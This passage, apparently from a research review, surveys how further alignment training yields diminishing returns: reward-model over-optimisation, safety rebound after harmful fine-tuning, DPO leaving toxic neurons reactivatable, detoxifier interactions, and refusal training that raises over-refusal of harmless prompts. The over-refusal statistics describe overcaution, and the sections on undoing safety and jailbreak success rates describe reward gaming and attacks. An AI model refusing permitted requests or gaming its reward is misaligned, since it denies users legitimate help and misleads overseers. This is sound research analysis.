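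The same pattern appears in methods that don't use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. Quality rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose limit on KL divergence often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the largest model trained with it declined little. Among models of the same size, accuracy on the training pairs had no clear relation to summary quality, which fits Manacá's results.

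### Distance already travelled

Developers normally measure KL divergence from the model that entered the current stage, so every new stage begins at d = 0. Suppose one stage takes a model to d = 4 and the next moves it another 3. If distance is measured from the start of the second stage, the law in the table predicts a gain of 2.1 from that stage. But if the reward model has kept the same faults and the distances add up, the model has moved from 4 to 7 on the original curve and loses 0.3. The KL penalty that developers use to keep the model near its starting point also resets at each stage, so it allows the same drift again.

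Training a new reward model can change this result. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under their law, dividing reinforcement learning into k equal rounds and training a new reward model for each would raise the final gain by b × d × log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add. The extra gain comes only from the b term, because each reward model is trained on new data from the current model and the answers it scores therefore resemble its training data, while the loss from random error stays the same.

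Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on a model of 410 million parameters, again with a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, though a little remained after the fourth, and for most methods the gains tapered off after the third. Training each reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting every round from the original supervised model was robust. Runs that continued from the latest model, or from a blend, often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so a new reward model doesn't reliably undo damage already done to the language model.

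The amount of preference data sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(K, log M)

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of preference comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model achieves nothing more, and more data helps slowly. In their experiments M went from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises the square root of log M by only 40%. The formula fitted the measured gains closely, although for the smallest reward model plain log M did about as well. Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model as the judge and selected or reweighted existing answers, so the law still needs a test with human preferences and a model in training. It does suggest that another round on the same comparisons has little to offer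 a model that has already used up what they can teach.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a more general reason why safety training has limited effect. They argue that a language model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, a property they call elasticity. One part of elasticity is resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour when developers try to change it. The other is rebound, a tuned model's tendency to move back when later training pushes the other way, and to do so faster the more tuning it has had.

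Ji and colleagues' theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p needs −log₂ p bits, so lowering the training loss is the same as shortening the compressed text. A model of limited size compressing a huge pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset together will mostly fit the huge one. The theory then adds a third, still smaller dataset to represent later fine-tuning. If the pretraining data is k times the size of the alignment data, they derive that the fit to the alignment data changes on the order of k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

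The theorem is weaker support than it appears. It describes a model trained on all three datasets at once, whereas developers train on them in sequence, and the order could matter a lot. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues call their main theoretical limitation. The direction of the change is also unclear. Their formula subtracts the compressed length from a constant, so a rise in the result should mean a better fit, but they interpret it as a worse one. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the relative size of the two changes than about whether later training harms alignment.

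Ji and colleagues also tested resistance experimentally. They fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three points, then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, while the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229. The lower loss doesn't prove that going back is easier, because the two directions used different texts and some texts are easier for any model to predict.

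In a test of rebound, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but they lost safety faster during the unsafe training and ended up less safe. A test with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. With the film reviews, it also appeared when DPO was used for the second stage and when the negative training came first.

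Prediction error can explain the rapid initial fall without any pull towards pretraining. If a model gives an unsafe token a probability of 0.02, a training example containing that token produces a signal of 0.98, compared with 0.5 for a model that gives it a probability of 0.5. The saturation that weakens further safety training therefore makes the model more responsive to training in the opposite direction. Prediction error doesn't explain why the models with more safe training ended up less safe, so that result is stronger evidence than the initial fall that another cause is also involved.

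### Which examples undo alignment

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, apply the idea of elasticity to individual training examples. They fine-tuned two instruct models on harmless tasks, each time using 3,000 of about 15,000 examples. They selected the examples with the largest gradients, those with gradients near the median, or a random sample. Attack success rates after fine-tuning were as follows.

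| Model | Before | Largest gradients | Random | Near the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

Training on the examples with large gradients also left the models closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. For Qwen, the KL divergence from the pretrained model was 0.14 after training on these examples and 0.18 after training on the median group. A simpler explanation is that large gradients move a model further from its tuned state, whatever the direction. Bach and colleagues looked for evidence of a specific pull toward the pretrained model by comparing the gradients with the direction from the tuned weights back to the pretrained ones. They found a modest link in the final layer (correlations of 0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle layers.

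Many of the damaging examples had very short answers, such as a category label, where the tuned model would have written at length. This mismatch in format produced large gradients that had no evident connection with safety. A developer who adds a harmless task to a tuned model may therefore combine weak signals from refusals the model has already learned with strong signals from unfamiliar formats. Capping the size of the gradients was not enough to prevent the damage, so the content of the examples also matters.

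### A rival account of rebound

Huang and colleagues also trained models in one direction and then the other, but found that the models rebounded quickly to the starting level however long the first stage lasted. The rebound occurred in both directions, with models first trained on misaligned answers recovering after a few training steps on harmless ones. The tests used base models with brief instruction training, so the results may not apply to a chatbot after full post-training.

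Huang and colleagues' explanation centres on the variety of the training data. In their equations, part of each update opposes the model's current behaviour, and this part grows when the model concentrates its probability on a few ways of answering. They tested the prediction with four sets of safe answers, from one fixed refusal template to a wide mix of styles. Models trained on narrower sets reached lower safety scores. They also lost safety faster than other models starting from the same score, even when the second stage of training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The experiments are consistent with the theory but don't confirm its mechanism, because the researchers could not measure the forces in their equations directly.

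They also found traces of earlier training that elasticity alone doesn't explain. After the second stage had brought a model's score back to its starting level, the model still gave the first-stage answers a higher probability than the original model did. When the researchers repeated the first stage, models with more of the earlier training learned faster. Earlier training can therefore make a later intervention more effective if the visible behaviour has worn off in between. These traces also make a repaired model less secure than it looks, because a few steps of harmful training can bring back misalignment that harmless training seemed to have removed.

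## Detoxification before and after instruction tuning

Measuring toxicity is a convenient way to test how earlier training changes the effect of a later intervention, because base and tuned models can both continue the same sentence.

### Starting rates and what later fine-tuning does to them

Hawkins and colleagues gave 2,400 prompts to four base models from Google and Meta and to the instruction-tuned version of each. Of these prompts, 1,000 were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 had high scores for severe toxicity, and 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. An output counted as toxic if a hate-speech classifier scored it above 0.5. The researchers then briefly fine-tuned the instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content.

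| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

The developers' own tuning lowered the overall rate in all four pairs, by about a third for Llama-2 and by nine-tenths for Gemma-2-2B. But the rate rose on some topics. On the 100 prompts about gender, Llama-2's rate went from 7% to 15%, though a difference of eight outputs could be due to chance.

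These are 2024 figures for small models, and newer results vary just as much. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured an average toxicity score of 50.4 out of 100 for Mistral-7B on challenging prompts, and 39.3 for a version with supervised fine-tuning, in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* Wehner and Fritz (2025) found that the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-1B produced almost no toxic responses in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. But instruction tuning doesn't by itself make a model less toxic. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) counted how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, and got 38.2% for the base Falcon-7B and 38.5% for the instruct version.

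Hawkins and colleagues suggest two explanations for the rise in toxicity after tuning on Dolly. The models may forget their safety training, in which case their toxicity rates should drift back to those of their base versions. Or they may learn from the new data, in which case the rates should converge. The figures fit the second explanation better. Gemma-2B ended well above its base rate, while Llama-2, the most toxic base model, ended lowest. Across all six models, including two Phi models whose base versions Microsoft has not released, rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before Dolly and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it.

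Deliberate detoxification can produce the same convergence. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote a hate-speech dataset into harmless language and fine-tuned four base models on the result. The share of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from between 54% and 79%, depending on the model, to between 13% and 18%.

If the training data largely determines how toxic a model ends up, the effect of training depends on whether the model starts above or below that level. A dataset that makes a base model less toxic could then make a much less toxic tuned model worse. Shao and colleagues used only base models, so their results don't test this, but the Dolly results show that harmless data can raise a low toxicity rate.

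Hawkins and colleagues also measured the toxicity of 12 variants that other developers had made from tuned models and shared online. An "uncensored" version of Llama-2's chat model had a toxicity rate of 10.0%, slightly above that of the original base model. But when Gemma-2-2B was altered to refuse less, its rate rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%. Assuming the alteration did reduce refusals, that model's low toxicity doesn't depend much on them.

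### What preference training changes inside the model

Each neuron i in a transformer's feed-forward layers adds m_i × v_i to the model's running representation, where v_i is a fixed output vector and m_i is an activation that depends on the text. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the neurons that promote toxic words in GPT-2 medium. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's final layer, which gave them a direction for toxicity. They then selected the 128 output vectors closest to that direction. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final layer lowered the average toxicity score on challenging prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

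Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Their cosine similarity to the originals, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, stayed above 0.99. Small changes spread over many layers had moved the model's representations away from the regions that activate the toxic neurons. The model kept the ability to produce toxic text, and reactivating those neurons brought the behavior back.

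In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from changes in the most toxic neurons. In each pre-DPO model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO averages and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

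The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. A little over half of all neurons contributed less to the toxic direction than before, and the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether a neuron's output vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation had been positive or negative. Among these neurons, those pointing towards toxicity became less active, and those pointing away became more active.

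Copying the new activations of all four groups of neurons reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama-3.1-8B and exceeded the full effect in GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B. The larger effect is unsurprising because the groups exclude every neuron whose change pushed towards toxicity.

Suppose a second method now targets the toxic neurons by multiplying their activations by a factor α. If w is the toxic direction, the method removes

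(1 − α) × m_i × (v_i · w)

from each neuron's contribution. Take a neuron with v_i · w = 1 whose activation DPO has lowered from 2 to 0.5. Halving the activation would have removed 1 unit of toxicity before DPO but removes only 0.25 after it. The second method finds its target intact but less used, and does a quarter as much.

By contrast, steering that subtracts a fixed amount of the toxic direction doesn't depend on m_i, so it should remove as much as before, and perhaps more than the model now needs. Deleting the toxic vectors from the weights might barely change ordinary output, but it would remove something an attacker could reactivate. These are predictions from the mechanism, and how well they hold should vary by model, since much more of DPO's effect came through the toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium than in Llama.

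Preference training can also make the remaining toxicity harder to detect in a model's activations. Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B with DPO, then tested whether probes, simple classifiers that read activations, could still distinguish toxic responses from harmless ones. When a text classifier had chosen the preferred answers, the toxic response rate fell from 23% to 11%, and newly trained probes scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a probe had chosen them, the rate fell only to 14%, but new probes scored 0.93. A method applied afterwards that relies on finding toxicity in the activations might work better on the second model. The experiment used a single training run and 100 test prompts, so the difference needs replication.

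### Fine-tuning followed by steering

In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested LLaMA-3-8B with fine-tuning alone, steering alone, both, and neither. Their tables label the starting model "Base Model", but they say they use instruction-tuned versions unless stated otherwise.

Wang and colleagues' method estimates which attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, are necessary and sufficient for toxic output. Fine-tuning then concentrates toxicity in those heads. Steering shifts the heads' activations along the average difference in activations between toxic sentences and their non-toxic paraphrases. They measured average toxicity scores on prompts derived from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech.

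| Heads changed | Neither | Fine-tuning only | Steering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.2499 | 0.2200 | 0.2381 | 0.2011 |
| 36 | 0.2499 | 0.2305 | 0.1829 | 0.1689 |

Wang and colleagues highlight the drop from 0.2499 to 0.2200 with fine-tuning and then to 0.1689 with steering added, and suggest that fine-tuning captures most of the possible gain. But fine-tuning accounts for only 37% of that total drop, and the 0.2200 and 0.1689 results come from different numbers of heads. With 36 heads, the best configuration, fine-tuning alone achieves 24% of the combined reduction and steering alone achieves 83%. With 18 heads, fine-tuning achieves more than steering, 61% against 24%, but the combined result is worse.

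The two methods interfered little with each other. With 36 heads, steering lowered the score by 0.067 on the original model and by 0.062 on the fine-tuned one, about 92% as much. With 18 heads, it lowered the score more after fine-tuning (0.019) than before (0.012), as expected if fine-tuning made toxicity easier to target. But the starting score has a reported uncertainty of ±0.034, larger than the whole effect of fine-tuning, so neither difference is reliable and the results are compatible with the two effects being additive.

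Steering also reduced ToxiGen scores for other instruction-tuned models, by 22% for Vicuna-7B, 24% for Mistral-7B and 40% for Qwen-7B. Two human raters who judged 60 of LLaMA's outputs without knowing which method produced them also found less toxicity, with an average score of 0.184 against 0.240.

On another dataset, doubling the steering strength across 72 of LLaMA's heads cut toxicity from 0.323 to 0.011, but the model's fluency rating also fell, from 1.28 to 0.45 on a three-point scale. Garbled text rarely counts as toxic, so a broken model can look safe if only toxicity is measured.

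### Adding prompts to a change inside the model

Suau and colleagues' method, AURA, turns down neurons according to how well they detect toxicity. It measures how well each neuron's peak activation separates 500 toxic sentences from 2,000 harmless ones, using a score (AUROC) of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It then multiplies the output of every neuron that does better than chance by

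α = 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron scoring 0.75 keeps half its output, and a perfect detector would be silenced. There is no strength setting to tune.

Suau and colleagues combined AURA with 11 prompts telling Falcon-7B-instruct to be polite, ethical or harmless. AURA alone reduced toxicity 2.20-fold. On average, the prompts alone reduced it 1.28-fold, and the prompts with AURA reduced it 2.35-fold. Adding a prompt to AURA therefore improved the result by only about 7%.

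The average toxicity rates show the same thing.

| | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Without AURA | 38.5% | 30.9% |
| With AURA | 17.5% | 16.6% |

The prompts reduced toxicity by 7.6 points in the original model and by 0.9 points in the model with AURA. AURA's lower starting toxicity cannot explain all of this difference, because the shift in log-odds also shrank, from 0.34 to 0.06. If each method had kept its full proportional effect, the two together would have reduced toxicity about 2.8-fold.

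The prompt's wording also mattered. Three of the 11 prompts gave a reversed return, with toxicity higher when they were combined with AURA than with AURA alone. One of the three asked for text without harmful, racist or sexist content, and it failed to lower toxicity even without AURA. The best prompt asked for what a peaceful and wise person such as Gandhi might say, and with AURA it lowered the toxicity rate to 13.1%.

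Instruction tuning can also increase the return from a safety prompt, but it can make a harmful prompt more effective too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, the version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

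AURA offers some protection against harmful prompts. Suau and colleagues tested 12 prompts that asked Falcon-7B-instruct for hostile or offensive text, which raised its toxicity 1.58-fold on average. AURA halved the rate, usually bringing it below that of the original model with no prompt. It did little against a request to write like a "combative, unethical, and foolish person", where toxicity fell only from 76.7% to 69.7%. Suau and colleagues think the sentences they used to find toxic neurons didn't cover ideas such as foolishness and unethical behaviour.

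### A correction that made toxicity worse

Some detoxifiers borrow from a second model. Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, trained a small three-layer network on safety data and mixed its final representation into that of a larger model:

h = 0.1 × A × h_small + 0.9 × h_large

The matrix A maps the small model's representation to the large model's. Without it, toxicity rose by 0.9 to 1.3 points on a 100-point scale in three of the four models tested. The small model had learned from safer text, but its representation didn't have the same meaning in the large model.

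With the translation, toxicity fell slightly in all four models. The largest drop was 3.3 points, in a model for financial text, while a medical model went from 46.18 to 46.17. The only chat model in the test went from 41.59 to 41.07, a drop that is hard to distinguish from noise without repeated runs.

The chat model was the same "uncensored" Llama-2 variant that Hawkins and colleagues found to be more toxic than its base version. It still had plenty of toxic output to remove, so the weak result is better evidence about the method than about diminishing returns after safety tuning.

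### The same detoxifier on base and tuned models

Suau and colleagues tested AURA on both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon-7B. It lowered toxicity from 38.2% to 18.0% in the base model and from 38.5% to 17.5% in the instruct version, so prior tuning does not always weaken a detoxifier. But Falcon's instruction tuning had not reduced toxicity, so the result doesn't show how well AURA works after tuning that has.

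Singh and colleagues provide a second pair, in which tuning had removed some of the toxicity. Their method collects toxic continuations written by the model itself and identifies the words that make them toxic. It then calculates which changes to the final layer would make those words more likely, and dampens the few directions that have the most effect. They compared this subspace method with two earlier detoxifiers, DETOX and EigenShift, and also tested it in combination with each. The table gives average toxicity scores out of 100, with the reduction from the untreated model in brackets.

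| Method | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 39.3 |
| DETOX | 34.8 (31%) | 28.7 (27%) |
| EigenShift | 34.6 (31%) | 24.6 (37%) |
| Subspace method | 31.4 (38%) | 25.9 (34%) |
| DETOX + subspace | 29.7 (41%) | 26.2 (33%) |
| EigenShift + subspace | 28.3 (44%) | 21.2 (46%) |

Used alone, each of the three methods reduced toxicity by fewer points after instruction tuning than before. As a percentage of the starting score, the reduction was slightly smaller for DETOX and the subspace method but larger for EigenShift. The subspace method removed 19.0 points (38%) before tuning and 13.4 points after. A 38% reduction would have removed 14.8 points from the tuned model, so the tuned model's lower starting score accounts for about three-quarters of the difference.

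The side effect grew more noticeably. The subspace method raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 1.5 on the base model and 3.2 on the tuned one. The tuned model therefore lost about twice as much fluency for a smaller improvement.

The subspace method lost more of its effect when it was applied after another detoxifier than when it was applied to a tuned model. Used alone, it removed 38% of the base model's toxicity and 34% of the tuned model's. Applied after DETOX, it removed only 15% and 9% of the toxicity that remained. On the tuned model, the combination had a toxicity score of 26.2, no better than the 25.9 for the subspace method alone, although it did less damage to perplexity. Both methods suppress toxic directions inside the network, so they may remove much of the same toxicity. Combining the subspace method with EigenShift worked better and gave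 the lowest score on both models. But adding EigenShift made the result worse on GPT-J-6B, an older base model without safety tuning, where the score rose from 36.2 with the subspace method alone to 38.4.

Very few studies make matched comparisons of this kind. Detoxification researchers often choose base models because they produce enough toxic text to measure, and Wehner and Fritz say they avoided the instruction-tuned Gemma for this reason. The Falcon and Mistral pairs are informative partly because their tuned versions are still quite toxic, but this also makes those versions poor stand-ins for a model with thorough safety training.

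The published results can't establish whether a detoxifier cuts toxicity by the same proportion in an instruction-tuned model as in a base model, loses that effect, or increases toxicity. A developer who reads that a method halves toxicity in a base model has no good basis for expecting the same in a finished chatbot, and would have to measure it.

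## More refusal training on models that already refuse

Refusal is easier than toxicity to study in thoroughly tuned models. A model trained to refuse still answers some harmful requests, and further training can also change how often it refuses harmless ones. Researchers can therefore add another round of refusal training and track the rates of harmful-prompt refusal (H) and benign refusal (B).

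### Five Arabic-capable models

The most detailed test of this kind is the Arabic study by Zbib and colleagues. It covers 130 training runs on five instruct models: ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, which specialise in Arabic, and the multilingual Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The test set, AraSafe, contains 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts, all written by people. Every model already refused most of the harmful prompts, with H ranging from 69.9 for Qwen2.5-7B to 86.2 for ALLaM. B ranged from 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B to 28.8 for Fanar.

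In the refusal-only runs, B passed 80 within 10 steps in ALLaM, Fanar and Llama, faster than in the other models. Each step used 32 examples, so 320 refusals were enough to make these three models refuse nearly everything. They also had the highest starting H, which may mean that a model with more refusal training reaches this point sooner. But both slower models belong to the Qwen family, so a difference between families would explain the pattern equally well.

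Stopping early helped some models much more than others. After 10 steps of training on refusals alone, Qwen 7B had a B of 18.4 and an H of 92.0, about the same as its best run on mixed data. Five steps later, its B had reached 38.6. ALLaM had no comparable stopping point. It reached an H of 92.3 after five steps, but its B was already 30.0, compared with 16.5 for a mixed-data run with the same H.

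The mixed data combined refusals with helpful answers to ordinary questions. For each model, Zbib and colleagues tried three to six ratios and chose the run with the lowest B among those with an H of at least 90. The chosen runs had an H of about 90 to 93 and a B of 14 to 23. The selection rule brings H close to 90, so we can't tell from these runs whether the return depends on the starting model. The runs in which every model received 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals are a better comparison.

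| Model | B | H | Gain in H | Log-odds shift in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 → 18.8 | 69.9 → 92.0 | 22.1 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 → 22.6 | 71.1 → 92.0 | 20.9 | 1.54 |
| Fanar | 28.8 → 8.6 | 74.7 → 79.0 | 4.3 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6 → 26.1 | 79.6 → 93.5 | 13.9 | 1.30 |
| ALLaM | 19.4 → 17.7 | 86.2 → 92.4 | 6.2 | 0.67 |

Apart from Fanar, the models that started with a higher H gained less. Their log-odds also shifted less, so the ceiling on H doesn't fully explain the smaller gains. This pattern is consistent with models getting a weaker training signal from refusals they already produce. The comparison is loose because the models differ in many ways besides their starting H.

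Fanar started with by far the highest B, and the mix mostly taught it to stop refusing harmless questions. When refusals made up 20% of the mix instead of 5%, its chosen run reached a B of 14.0 and an H of 90.0, both better than the original model's. ALLaM, which had the second-highest starting B, also improved on both rates. The other three models refused few harmless questions to begin with, and the same kind of data made them refuse more.

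As H rose, each further point of H came with a larger increase in B. Qwen 7B's first 22.5 points of H raised B by 10.3 points. Among its runs with an H above 95, the one with the lowest B gained another 2.7 points of H and added 8.7 points to B, about seven times as much B per point of H. In log-odds, the ratio only doubled, so much of the increase comes from the ceiling on H. Across the four models that reached an H of 95, raising the target from 90 to 95 added 7.8 to 23.4 points to B. The highest figure, for ALLaM, depends heavily on the exact cutoff, since another ALLaM run reached an H of 94.8 with a B of only 24.3.

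Room to improve doesn't guarantee a large gain either. The harmful training prompts were machine-translated into Modern Standard Arabic. On harmful prompts in Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters), Qwen 7B's H rose only from 30.0 to 43.3, a log-odds shift of 0.58, which is about a third of its shift on AraSafe. None of the five models reached 90 on Arabizi. The test had only 210 harmful Arabizi prompts, and the automated judge was less accurate on them (77.5%) than on other forms of Arabic.

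The judge's errors also affect the main results. In a balanced part of the human audit, the judge's labels gave a B of 16.7 and an H of 82.0, while human labels gave 23.3 and 76.7, so the true trade-off may be worse than reported. Zbib and colleagues repeated only the chosen mixed-data runs with three random seeds. Across those seeds, H had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 1.1 points, and Fanar's average H was just under 90. They also didn't keep the number of examples used at each ratio, so some of the differences between ratios may reflect the amount of training.

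### Preference training and a guard on top

Zbib and colleagues next applied DPO to the chosen models, with 10,000 harmful and 10,000 benign pairs. Qwen 7B's B fell from 18.6 to 13.7 and its H from 92.4 to 89.5. This reversed about half of the earlier rise in B but only an eighth of the gain in H, a tradeoff many developers would accept. The tradeoff was much worse for ALLaM, which lost 4.2 points of H while B fell by only 0.2.

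Llama and Qwen 3B started this stage with almost the same refusal rates, but DPO moved them in opposite directions. Both had an H of 92.8, with a B of 22.0 for Llama and 22.6 for Qwen 3B. Training raised Llama's B to 31.3 and its H to 96.2, and lowered Qwen 3B's B to 17.9 and its H to 86.1. A model's two refusal rates are therefore not enough to predict how more training will change it.

Returns reversed in three of the four models with direct measurements, where H fell even though half of the pairs ranked a refusal above a harmful answer. The benign pairs don't explain the split, because runs that used pairs of two helpful answers, instead of pairs that ranked a helpful answer above a refusal, differed by a median of only 0.4 points of B and 0.3 points of H. Most of the DPO results come from single runs, and one Llama run ended with a B of 74.8 when similar runs ended near 30. Zbib and colleagues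 treat it as a sign of fragility and don't offer a mechanism.

They also added Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, to each model before and after the mixed-data training. The table gives each rate without and with the guard.

| Model | B before training | H before training | B after training | H after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4 → 19.4 | 86.2 → 86.7 | 16.5 → 16.9 | 92.3 → 89.2 |
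| Fanar | 28.8 → 5.4 | 74.7 → 82.2 | 14.0 → 22.0 | 90.0 → 93.7 |
| Llama | 10.6 → 14.0 | 79.6 → 81.7 | 22.0 → 18.5 | 92.8 → 89.9 |
| Qwen 3B | 9.5 → 10.1 | 71.1 → 72.8 | 22.6 → 14.8 | 92.8 → 82.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 8.3 → 8.8 | 69.9 → 71.5 | 18.6 → 11.6 | 92.4 → 86.9 |

The guard raised H in all five models before the extra training and lowered it in four of them afterwards. A guard that only blocks answers couldn't do this. It can't turn a refusal into an answer, so it shouldn't lower the refusal rate on either harmful or harmless prompts. Yet with the guard, the trained Qwen 3B refused about 130 fewer harmful prompts, and the original Fanar refused about 2,500 fewer harmless ones.

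The paper doesn't explain how the guard was connected to the models. A "safe" verdict from the guard may have overridden the model's refusal, blocked answers may have been replaced with a message that the judge didn't count as a refusal, or the guarded tests may have used newly generated answers and different settings. An override alone doesn't explain the result well, because it should also have lowered refusal in the other four models before the extra training, but both rates rose or stayed level in those models. Llama Guard 3 also doesn't officially support Arabic. Until someone identifies the cause, the result is weak evidence that guards become harmful on tuned models.

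### How quickly extra examples lose value

Another way to study diminishing returns is to vary the amount of safety data. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied it for Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. Supervised safety training had already brought the model's average safety score to 87.1. The score is the percentage of answers to unsafe requests that a judge found harmless. They then added preference training on different numbers of examples.

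| Examples | Safety score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.90 | 4.06 |
| 5,000 | 91.35 | 5.01 |
| 10,000 | 93.21 | 7.02 |
| 20,000 | 95.85 | 8.86 |
| 30,000 | 96.73 | 8.46 |
| 50,000 | 96.40 | 7.21 |
| 53,101 (all) | 96.89 | 6.26 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that returns diminish beyond 20,000 examples, which is right for a developer who pays for each example. But each doubling of the data lowered the log-odds of an unsafe answer by about 0.27 up to 20,000 examples and by about 0.21 after that. Most of the flattening therefore occurs because returns are measured per example and fewer unsafe answers remain, and much less of it because each doubling has a weaker effect.

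Over-refusal peaked at 20,000 examples and then fell by nearly a third. The model may first learn a crude rule, such as refusing anything with a sensitive image, and need more data to learn the exceptions. ALLaM showed a similar pattern in the Arabic study. With 30% refusals in the mix, its B fell from 39.9 after 50 steps to 19.5 after 200. Llama did not recover in the same way, so developers can't count on longer training to undo over-refusal.

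Some reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, need very few safety training examples. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained one such model, s1.1-7B, on three safety datasets and on ten examples from each. *STAR-1* (2025) introduced one of the datasets, which pairs 1,000 harmful requests with reasoned safe answers. The other two are DirectRefusal, which uses short, fixed refusals, and R1-ACT, which trains the model to judge whether a request is harmful before it responds. The table includes over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

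| Dataset | Examples | Safe answers | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 0% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 48.2% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 50.2% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 69.8% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 50.8% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 56.2% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 18.8% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. That may be true, but the results in the last column could also mean that the model learned to refuse about half of all alarming-looking prompts, harmful or not, which would also give it a good safety score. The other 949 R1-ACT examples raised safety by 10 points and cut over-refusal by 37 points, so they were mainly useful for teaching the model when not to refuse.

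On BeaverTails, another set of harmful prompts, training on more examples gave worse results for two of the three training datasets. Ten STAR-1 examples cut the share of harmful answers from 55.1% to 3.1%, while all 1,000 cut it only to 17.1%. For R1-ACT, the share was 28.8% with ten examples and 40.0% with 959. In both cases the ten-example model also refused more harmless prompts, so it may have scored better because it refused more prompts of every kind.

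Training on the full datasets also reduced the model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%. When Xie and colleagues first had the model rewrite the training answers in its own words, accuracy fell less, to between 42.3% and 48.7%, and safety scores were above 96%. Much of the loss therefore came from unfamiliar wording rather than from learning to refuse.

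Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, noticed that some reasoning models show strong internal signs of refusal while thinking, then lose them just before they answer. They measured this drop with a small classifier applied to the model's activations, and selected the 700 training examples that produced the largest drops. They then compared training on these examples with training on the full set of 40,000. The table gives attack success rates for two reasoning models.

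| Model and test | Before | 700 examples | 40,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B, JailbreakBench | 32.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| R1-7B, JailbreakBench | 31.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| R1-8B, WildJailbreak | 19.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
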